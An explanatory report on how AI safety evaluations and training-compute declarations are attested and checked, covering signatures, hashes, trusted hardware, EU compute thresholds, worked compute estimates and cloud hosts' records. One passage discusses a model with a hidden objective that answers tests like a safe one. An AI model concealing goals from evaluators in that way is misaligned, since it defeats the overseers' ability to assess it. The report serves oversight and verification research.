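# How AI safety evaluations and compute use are attested, shared and checked

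## Who tells whom what, and what checking means

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something harmful, such as helping a user break into a computer network. Companies that train large models run these tests and report the results to people who cannot look inside the company. They also state which model they tested and, in some cases, how much computing went into training it, since governments use training compute as a rough proxy for risk. An attestation is a statement of this sort that someone vouches for by name, by signature or with a hardware key. Customers, insurers and governments all act on attestations. How much they can rely on one depends a good deal on what they do with it, which can range from filing it to rerunning the whole test.

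### The parties and their statements

The developer trains the model and makes the first statements about it. A cloud host rents out computing power for training, serves a finished model to customers, or does both. An outside evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's claims, and is neither the developer nor a regulator. A regulator is a public authority that applies the law to the other three. One company can hold two of these roles. Google, for example, trains models and also rents out data centres.

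*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps what each of these parties can observe. Developers have their own internal test results and user data. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage. Evaluators see what the developer lets them see, and some earn money from the companies they evaluate. A cloud host knows which machines it rented, to whom and for how long. Even the developer may need information from the host.

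Most of what they tell each other falls into three kinds of statement. The first is a safety evaluation result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample statement in which an evaluator says that in three weeks of testing through an API (an interface for sending a model questions and getting answers back), it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The limits on time and access are part of the result, because without them the evaluator would be claiming far more than it knows.

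The second kind of statement identifies the model that was tested, because a result is of little use if the recipient doesn't know which model it concerns. A name is not always enough, since versions of the same model can score differently. NVIDIA (2026) published two sets of scores for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, one for a version that stores its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in a 16-bit format and one for a compressed version. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the 16-bit version scored 71.9 and the compressed version 69.7. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the compressed version scored slightly higher, 87.9 to 87.0. These are capability scores and the gaps are small, but a safety result for one version is likewise only indirect evidence about the other.

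A hash identifies a model exactly. It is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same weights by comparing hashes, without sending the file. The hash carries no information about how the model behaves. Nemotron's two versions, for example, behave much alike but have unrelated hashes.

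The third kind is the compute declaration, a developer's or cloud host's statement of how much computing was used and for what. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a decimal point. FLOP measure the total amount of computing, not its speed. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its most demanding rules at 10^25 FLOP. A chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take almost 800 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

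The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for developers of general-purpose models, has fields for the last two statements. Its sample entry for training compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the field for the model's authenticity, developers give evidence "where available", such as a hash if they distribute the files or a web address if they offer the model as a service. A web address is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer can change the weights behind it without changing the address.

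### Four questions a recipient can ask

Suppose a regulator receives a signed file from a developer. In it, the developer reports that a model, identified by its hash, gave useful answers to 3 of 100 questions about making a biological weapon, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The regulator can ask four questions. Did the file come from the named sender? Has anyone altered it? Is the reported result true? Does that result support the conclusion?

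The sender of a message computes a digital signature from it using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and belongs to exactly this message. *Digital Signatures*, by NIST, the US standards institute, lists only two assurances: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assume that the recipient has the right public key and that nobody has stolen a copy of the private one. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the sender to disown the statement later.

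A signature can also tie a statement to a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer signs claims about training data, code, settings and hardware together with the hash of the finished model file. A customer who downloads the model can then confirm that it is the file the claims were signed for and not a substitute.

None of this shows whether the claims are true. The web-standards body W3C, in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, make the same distinction between integrity and truthfulness. Their sample statement, for an invented company's résumé-screening model, has a version number, a hash, test scores and a place for a signature. The signature would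 be just as valid if the company had picked an easy test set. They argue that it still makes lying riskier, because if someone later shows a score to be false, the company cannot claim it reported a different one.

The fourth question remains open even when the developer's statement is true. In the example, the model may really have answered 3 questions out of 100, but a more skilled questioner might have got it to answer 40. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. The paper's main case is a model with a hidden objective. Such a model gives the same answers under test as a model that never had the objective, so no number of good answers can rule it out. For narrower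 claims, such as limits on demographic bias or the presence of some capability, the paper accepts that testing a model's outputs is often enough. The regulator's answer to the fourth question therefore depends on how broad the developer's conclusion is, and "safe to release" is a very broad conclusion.

### Why confidentiality gets in the way

Inspecting what a claim describes is the obvious way to resolve doubts about whether it is true, but inspection exposes information that one side or the other has good reason to keep secret.

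To run a test, the model and the test questions must be on the same computer. If the computer belongs to the evaluator, the evaluator holds a copy of the weights, which may have cost a great deal to produce and which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. If it belongs to the developer, the developer can read the questions and train the next model to do well on them. Testing through an API is a version of the second arrangement. The weights stay safe, but every question passes through the developer's servers, and the evaluator cannot see which weights produced the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a data centre that both sides trust. This would protect the weights and the questions, but the evaluator might still struggle to confirm that the developer had supplied the right model.

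Compute figures and training methods are sensitive because competitors would like to have them, so the EU form gives some recipients more detail than others. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, can request the training compute to two significant figures. National authorities get the order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model get no compute figure. The AI Office also gets a figure for the number of parameters (the model's weights), while the other recipients get a range.

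Some test results are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be useful to someone who wants to build one, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold such details. They conclude that publication alone cannot give outsiders good grounds for trust, and that independent experts must examine the confidential material and publish their findings. This seems right, but the public would then have to take the experts' word, so it matters who pays them.

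### The degrees of checking

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and give a training compute figure as an example. Much of what recipients might call checking does not meet that definition. The table lists the degrees of checking, from the one that relies most on trust to the one that relies least on it.

| Degree | What it costs the recipient | What the developer must reveal |
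|---|---|---|
| Filing the statement | Almost nothing | The statement |
| Reading it for completeness | Some staff time and a list of required items | Whatever is on the list |
| Asking follow-up questions | Expert time | Methods, and staff who can explain them |
| Inspecting records | Weeks or months of skilled work under confidentiality terms | Logs, compute records, internal decisions |
| Repeating the measurement | Computing, test materials and people to run them | Access to the model or training run, and the exact settings |
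| Verifying by cryptography or hardware | Suitable chips, specialist engineering, code that both sides approve | Hashes and signed reports; the weights can stay secret |

The burden on the recipient mostly rises down the table. The developer's exposure also rises until the last row, where it drops, which explains much of the interest in hardware.

If a statement is signed, filing it gives the recipient evidence for a later dispute, but filing does almost nothing to check the statement. Scher and Thiergart write that self-reported evaluations provide "very little confidence" on their own. Reading for completeness catches blanks and vague answers, but not an invented number in the right format. The EU form, for instance, asks for both the compute figure and how the developer measured it, so a reader can see whether either is missing. Wasi and colleagues propose using software to do this reading.

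Follow-up questions test whether a developer's account is consistent. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews with a developer's staff as feasible within a year, and value them because people can speak to loosely worded commitments that no technical instrument can measure. The answers still come from the developer, though. Records are better evidence in that respect, since employees made most of them for other purposes before anyone asked. An inspector who compares them with the company's stated policy can find tests that the company ran and left out of its report, but will probably miss anything outside the sample of records.

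Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lightest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that level, the auditor runs some tests but relies heavily on what the company tells it. An audit that rests on direct evidence, including internal records and repeated tests, might cost $1 million or more.

Repeating the measurement, even for only a sample of results, is the first degree of checking at which the recipient produces its own number. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2 per cent of submitted results, including at least one from each submitting organisation per cycle, and flag any result that falls outside the reported margin of error. On average, each submission would have a one in fifty chance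 of being rerun, so the scheme would deter cheating only if the consequences of being caught were serious. How much weight to give a rerun is a matter of judgement. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a grading scheme for AI agents, evidence from the developer's own runs receives a credit of 0.85 after an integrity check, a published test that anyone can rerun receives 0.95, and testing by a party independent of both developer and assessor receives 1.00. Someone who suspects the developer of lying would want a larger gap between the credit for the developer's own runs and the other two.

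The last degree replaces some of the trust in people with trust in mathematics and chips. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated and encrypted part of a processor, and it is designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter the programs and data inside it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere learn what is running inside. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs that hash with a key that the software's operator cannot reach. The person elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they approved. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends the idea from software to claims about a model. The party making the claim measures the operation, its inputs and its outputs, and a signature binds the measurements together.

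For safety tests, this offers a way around the problem of whose computer to use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the developer's weights and the auditor's questions into a TEE, where neither side can see the other's secret. The signed result includes hashes of the weights and the test code, so a recipient who trusts the chip knows that this code ran on this model and produced this score. That answers the third question well, but only for this narrow claim. It doesn't answer the fourth, because the signed result doesn't show whether the test was a strong one.

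The chip itself must also be secure. Scher and Thiergart were unsure in 2024 whether existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They point out that where the hardware is not good enough, inspectors can often rely on physical access instead, sitting beside the developer's researchers to watch the test. The developer then gives up some of the secrecy that the hardware was supposed to protect.

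## Estimating and declaring training compute

The core of a compute declaration is one number, nearly always an estimate, which anyone who knows a few facts about the training run can recalculate. Developers derive it either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods appear in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission published the guidelines in July, two weeks before the duties they explain took effect. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

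### The thresholds

The EU has two main thresholds for training compute. Under the first, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its developer must document it. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

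The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes integer operations, and it covers the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the European Commission but is below the threshold in both states.

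The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its rules, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The Commission can change the thresholds. A review of the compute threshold was among its internal priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

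### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed achieved during the run. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

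The developer knows N and L from its own logs or the cloud host's bill, and can look up H in the manufacturer's specifications. Utilisation is harder to determine. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so they run well below their peak. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large runs.

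Estimates within that range can fall on either side of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days (2.592 million seconds) at full speed. At 35 per cent utilisation the total is 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 40 per cent it is 1.04 × 10^25. The run crosses the threshold at about 38.6 per cent. Before training starts, a developer could choose either figure in good faith, and the choice decides whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

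The Commission's worked examples show how loose the utilisation assumption can be. For one unnamed language model, the Commission starts from 370,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip, assumes 50 per cent utilisation, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent, the same hours would give about 4 × 10^23. The difference does not matter in this case, because both figures are well above 10^23 and well below 10^25.

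### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. For a dense transformer, the standard kind of language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

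In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A token is counted each time the model sees it. In another example, the developer trained on 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times, so the token count, D, is about 10 trillion.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. But the formula has limits. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, P has to be the number of parameters active for one token, not the total. The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission restricts the formula to "large" models for this reason, but its footnote defines large by comparing the number of parameters with a twelfth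 of the text length in tokens, a test that practically every language model passes. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, instead compares a twelfth of the text length with the width of the model's layers, which is usually a few thousand. By that measure, training on very long texts can make the approximation inaccurate.

### The margin of error and the duty to notify

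Developers may use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. In the example above, a developer that reports 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin if the true total were 1.18 × 10^25. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. Developers compare the estimate itself with the threshold, and the Commission does not ask them to add the margin as a buffer.

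Developers have to estimate the total compute before pre-training (the long first stage of training, on a large body of general data) begins. The Commission reasons that they should do this because they plan large runs and set aside computing for them in advance. If the estimate reaches 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it falls short, the developer must keep track of actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model is in use, and notify the Commission if the total later reaches the threshold. For example, a developer that assumed 35 per cent utilisation and then measured 40 would have to notify the Commission partway through the run if the difference brought the total to the threshold.

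The notification should include the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. The developer may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still has the risk that they are meant to contain.

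Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers send these documents through the EU SEND platform, which protects their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. These protections do not show that the declared compute figure is right, and the listed contents of a notification do not include the logs or invoices behind it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply.

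### Testing a declaration for consistency

A reader who has the inputs for both methods can check one against the other. The parameter and token counts give the total compute. Dividing that total by the declared chip-hours gives the average speed of a chip, and dividing the average speed by the peak speed gives the utilisation that the run must have achieved. If the utilisation comes out at 5 per cent or 110 per cent, something in the declaration is wrong or missing.

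DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an old model but still a useful example for estimating training compute, because the company published all the inputs. It declared 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips, figures that the programmer Simon Willison highlighted at the time. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

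With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly putting the model at six times the EU threshold. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a more careful count of about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

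The declared hours come to about 10^10 chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged between 327 and 369 trillion operations per second. The H800's peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion, which makes the implied utilisation 33 to 37 per cent. This is well within Epoch AI's typical range, so the declaration passes this check.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's nominal peak is twice as high. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so the format doesn't change a total calculated from parameters and tokens. But it greatly affects an estimate based on chip hours, which requires choosing a peak speed. A comment on *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, took an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second and assumed 40 per cent utilisation, giving 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the results for that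 peak and two others.

| Peak speed per chip (operations per second) | Implied utilisation | Total if the reader assumes 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 33–37% | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,400 trillion (8-bit, LessWrong comment) | 23–26% | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit, nominal) | 17–19% | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of two, although they all start from the same hours. The Commission has a rule for averaging the peak speeds of different chips, but none for a run that mixes number formats. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the peak speed used to calculate it. Multiplying the two gives the actual average speed, so a developer that has measured this speed doesn't need either figure.

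None of the totals reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. To reach it in the declared hours, each chip would have had to average 996 trillion operations per second, which is above its 16-bit peak and about half its 8-bit peak. If the declared hours are right, a reader can be fairly sure that V3 is below the threshold.

As a further check, Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek declared for pre-training. Zhao and colleagues also report the run's utilisation as both 39 and 44 per cent of the 16-bit peak. The higher figure includes all comparisons between tokens, and the lower one leaves out the half that the model doesn't need. Both conventions are accepted, and the gap between the two figures is about as wide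 as the one that decided the worked example.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every figure comes from DeepSeek, and the measured speed probably rests on the same count of operations per token. The test can catch a declaration falsified in one place. If DeepSeek had declared only a quarter of the hours, each chip would have had to run at over 130 per cent of its 16-bit peak. But a company that understated its tokens and hours in the same proportion would pass. Catching that requires a figure from someone else, such as the cloud host's record of the hours.

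The same test works for a model above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, and Willison gives 15 trillion tokens and 30.84 million chip-hours for it. The formula yields 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and, for the H100 chips that Meta used, 33 per cent utilisation. The Austrian regulator RTR puts the total at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model would have stayed under the EU threshold only if utilisation had been below 10 per cent, so Meta would have had to notify under any reasonable assumptions. The choice of assumptions affects whether a provider must notify only when a model is fairly close to the threshold.

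### When the developer publishes nothing

Digital Magazin also points out that developers of closed models like GPT-4 and Gemini have not officially published exact compute figures. Outsiders have to estimate the inputs for these models too. Epoch AI makes these estimates for a public database, which covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to its *AI scaling*.

It sorts its estimates by confidence. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate 90% of the time. The factor is 10 for "Likely" estimates and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Even for a confident estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the 90% range runs from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Such estimates are precise enough to follow trends across the industry, but not to show that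 a particular developer should have notified the Commission.

When almost nothing is known about a training run, Epoch AI estimates its compute from the model's benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off how much compute a model with the observed scores would have needed. Training methods improve, and a developer with better methods gets the same scores from less compute, so the curve will overestimate how much it used. To correct for this, Epoch AI fits the curve only to models of similar efficiency, which requires judging how efficient the unknown model is.

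### What belongs in the total

The calculations so far have covered little more than pre-training. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission says developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, they should include only compute that directly updates the parameters. The table lists how the Commission treats particular kinds of work under the 10^25 rule.

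| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including samples it throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety evaluations and other diagnostic tests | No |
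| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to pick them. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer that collects text from the internet often cannot tell which of it a model wrote, let alone how much compute that took.

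The rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent", is harder to defend. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability, but the parent's training compute does not count toward the student's total. It would count in full if the developer copied the parent's weights instead. DeepSeek, for example, distilled reasoning skills from its R1 models into V3. Under the Commission's rules, V3's total would exclude the compute used to train R1 but would presumably include the compute used to generate R1's answers, as private synthetic data. A capable student can therefore stay far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission responds that it can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

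Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training, but the annex does not mention it by name. In a typical setup, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The parameter updates clearly count. The general rule and the treatment of discarded synthetic data both suggest that writing the answers counts too, and writing can take more compute than the updates. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens the model writes, writing takes 20 operations for every 6 used in training, or more than three quarters of the total. A developer that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the tokens it trained on would leave out the compute used to write the answers.

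The hardware-based method has the opposite problem. When a model generates text, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so the arithmetic units are often idle. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating samples a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Applying 40 per cent utilisation to the hours spent generating text would probably overestimate the compute by a wide margin. A declaration that covers much reinforcement learning is easier to test if it lists generation hours and training hours separately.

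Declared training compute mostly excludes discarded runs. Before training V3, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Those tests contributed only knowledge to V3, and the Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons people learn from it. The treatment of a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy is less clear. The work up to the saved copy should count because it survives in the final model, but the work after it is lost and, by the general rule, probably shouldn't count. The cloud host still bills for the excluded hours in both cases, so an honest declaration can be well below what the host has recorded.

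Repeated calculations cause a similar discrepancy. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. If they do this throughout the model, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. The chip's own counters would include the extra two, so a developer that relied on a utilisation figure from them would overstate its total by a third.

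### When another company changes the model

Further training by the original developer adds to the same total for as long as the model exists. If another company trains the model further, the Commission, as a rule of thumb, treats that company as the developer of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new model does too, and the second company must notify the Commission.

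A company that neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A third of the RTR's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that knows the figure could use nearly four times as much compute to change the model before the duties applied to it, which gives it a reason to find out. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

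The rule can also mean that no one has to declare a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The modified model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original. On a plain reading, neither company has to notify the Commission, unless the change to the model's capabilities is significant enough to override the rule of thumb. The Commission could still designate the model, but would have to find out about it without a declaration.

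## Checking a compute declaration against a cloud host's records

Even when nobody has to declare a model, the cloud host that rented out the chips may know something about it. The host bills by the hour, so its invoices record how many chip-hours a training run used, and the developer can't change that count. How useful the invoices are as a check depends on what else the host can see and whether it wants to look.

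### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the information cloud hosts already collect, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Record | Does the host have it? | What the host can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
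| Power use, traffic between machines and to the outside | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips are busy and whether they share a job |
| Activity of each chip's processor cores and memory | At some hosts | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, data, model and training settings | No | Nothing |

A customer can falsify much of the identity data but almost none of the billing data. Hosts avoid looking at customers' code and data because privacy is part of what they sell. Their terms generally let them look without permission only to keep the machines running or to obey the law. A host therefore doesn't know which model a customer is training, what data it is using, or whether it has run a particular safety test.

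The host often has to infer the purpose of a job too. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the internet. A job that serves a model to the public continually exchanges data over the internet. Researchers have trained software to sort jobs by such patterns, and on a dataset from MIT it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more.

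Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. If a host screened 1,000 large jobs, two of them frontier training runs, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Load patterns also change as training methods do. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and training on them, so a run that uses a lot of it probably won't have the steady load of a 2024 run.

### Comparing the two sets of figures

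A host or regulator could compare these records with a declaration, as in this invented example. A developer declares 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. It reports 7.2 million chip-hours at 35 per cent utilisation, on chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second. Its host has billed it for 12 million chip-hours over the same period.

1. The host finds all the developer's accounts, including those of subsidiaries and resellers, and confirms which chips they used.
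2. It calculates a ceiling. At full speed, 12 million chip-hours come to 4.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer cannot have done more than that on this host's machines. A ceiling below 10^25 would have ended the check, at least for a model trained entirely there.
3. It looks for the run. The logs show 10,000 chips working together for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours and matches the declaration. Smaller jobs account for the other 4.8 million.
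4. It compares the speeds. The chips' own counters put utilisation during those 30 days at 47 per cent, not 35. That would make the total 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.
5. It asks the developer to explain the differences.

The developer might answer that it repeated calculations to save memory. The Commission doesn't count these repeats. The explanation fits, since they can add a third to the arithmetic, and 35 per cent increased by a third is about 47 per cent. But the host cannot confirm it, because the repetition is set in the customer's code. Someone with access to the training settings would have to check.

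The 4.8 million unexplained hours are less suspicious than they look. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that a developer's total compute use can be two to four times that of the training run itself. Here it is only 1.7 times. The table lists the most likely innocent explanations for the gap and where to find evidence for them.

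| Difference | Innocent explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The host billed more hours than the developer declared | Chips stood idle | Power and activity records |
| The host billed more hours than the developer declared | Failed experiments or safety tests | The developer's own logs |
| The host billed more hours than the developer declared | The developer was serving an older model | Steady traffic to and from the internet |
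| The host measured higher utilisation | Repeated calculations | The developer's training settings |
| The host billed fewer hours than the developer declared | Part of the run took place elsewhere | Another host's bills |

Some of the extra hours might still count towards the total. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4.8 million chip-hours come to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer used a seventh of that for fine-tuning the model or generating private synthetic data for it, the model would be over the threshold. A regulator can therefore use the host's records to clear a developer whose ceiling is low, but can rarely use them to prove that a developer with a high ceiling under-declared. In that case, the records mainly help the regulator decide which questions to ask.

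### Giving hosts a formal role

Heim and colleagues propose that governments give cloud hosts four jobs. One is to protect models from theft. Hosts with good security already keep out opportunistic thieves, but not hackers working for a well-funded state. Another is to keep records of customers and their compute use, so that investigators could trace a model after an incident.

As verifiers, hosts would compare what a customer says with what the machines are doing. Before renting a developer enough chips for a very large run, they could also ask for proof that it had notified the government. This may be the paper's most practical suggestion, since the host only has to look at a document.

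As enforcers, cloud hosts would slow, pause or cut off customers that broke the rules. They can already close an account, but they cannot refuse to run a particular model, because they don't know which model is running.

The know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim propose covers the identity part of this work. They borrow it from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. A host would apply it only to customers above a compute threshold. In 2023 they suggested setting this threshold at about the level of GPT-4. The host would collect each company's registration papers and the names of its directors and ultimate owners, check them against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

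Egan and Heim propose that hosts issue warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reaches it without completing the checks. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second each would go from the second warning to the threshold in about six days, which leaves little time to investigate a chain of owners. Egan and Heim expect most checks to happen earlier, when the customer signs the contract, because companies have to order thousands of chips in advance.

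### Privacy, cost and business moving abroad

Customers have reason to worry about where these records might end up. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. To limit this risk, they propose leaving most records with the host, which would report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the host could report to the customer's own government instead. They also argue that nearly all of these customers are large companies, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. That is true, but it does little for a company trying to keep its training methods secret. They acknowledge that even technical data about a job can expose details of the customer's data.

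Copying the banking rules could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that the burden on cloud hosts would be smaller because very few customers would be above the threshold, and a host's sales team already looks into anyone who wants to spend tens of millions of dollars. This holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier, because a fixed threshold covers more customers each year as training runs grow. Raising it would keep the burden small, but more efficient training methods make smaller runs more capable, which is an argument for lowering it.

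Both papers acknowledge that strict rules in one country could send customers elsewhere. They recommend common international standards, perhaps under a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The US could also withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to take part. Heim and colleagues warn that this might damage the American chip industry, and it would work only while the US and its allies make the best chips.

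Rules may also achieve little if they aren't enforced. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply.

### What US rules require of hosts

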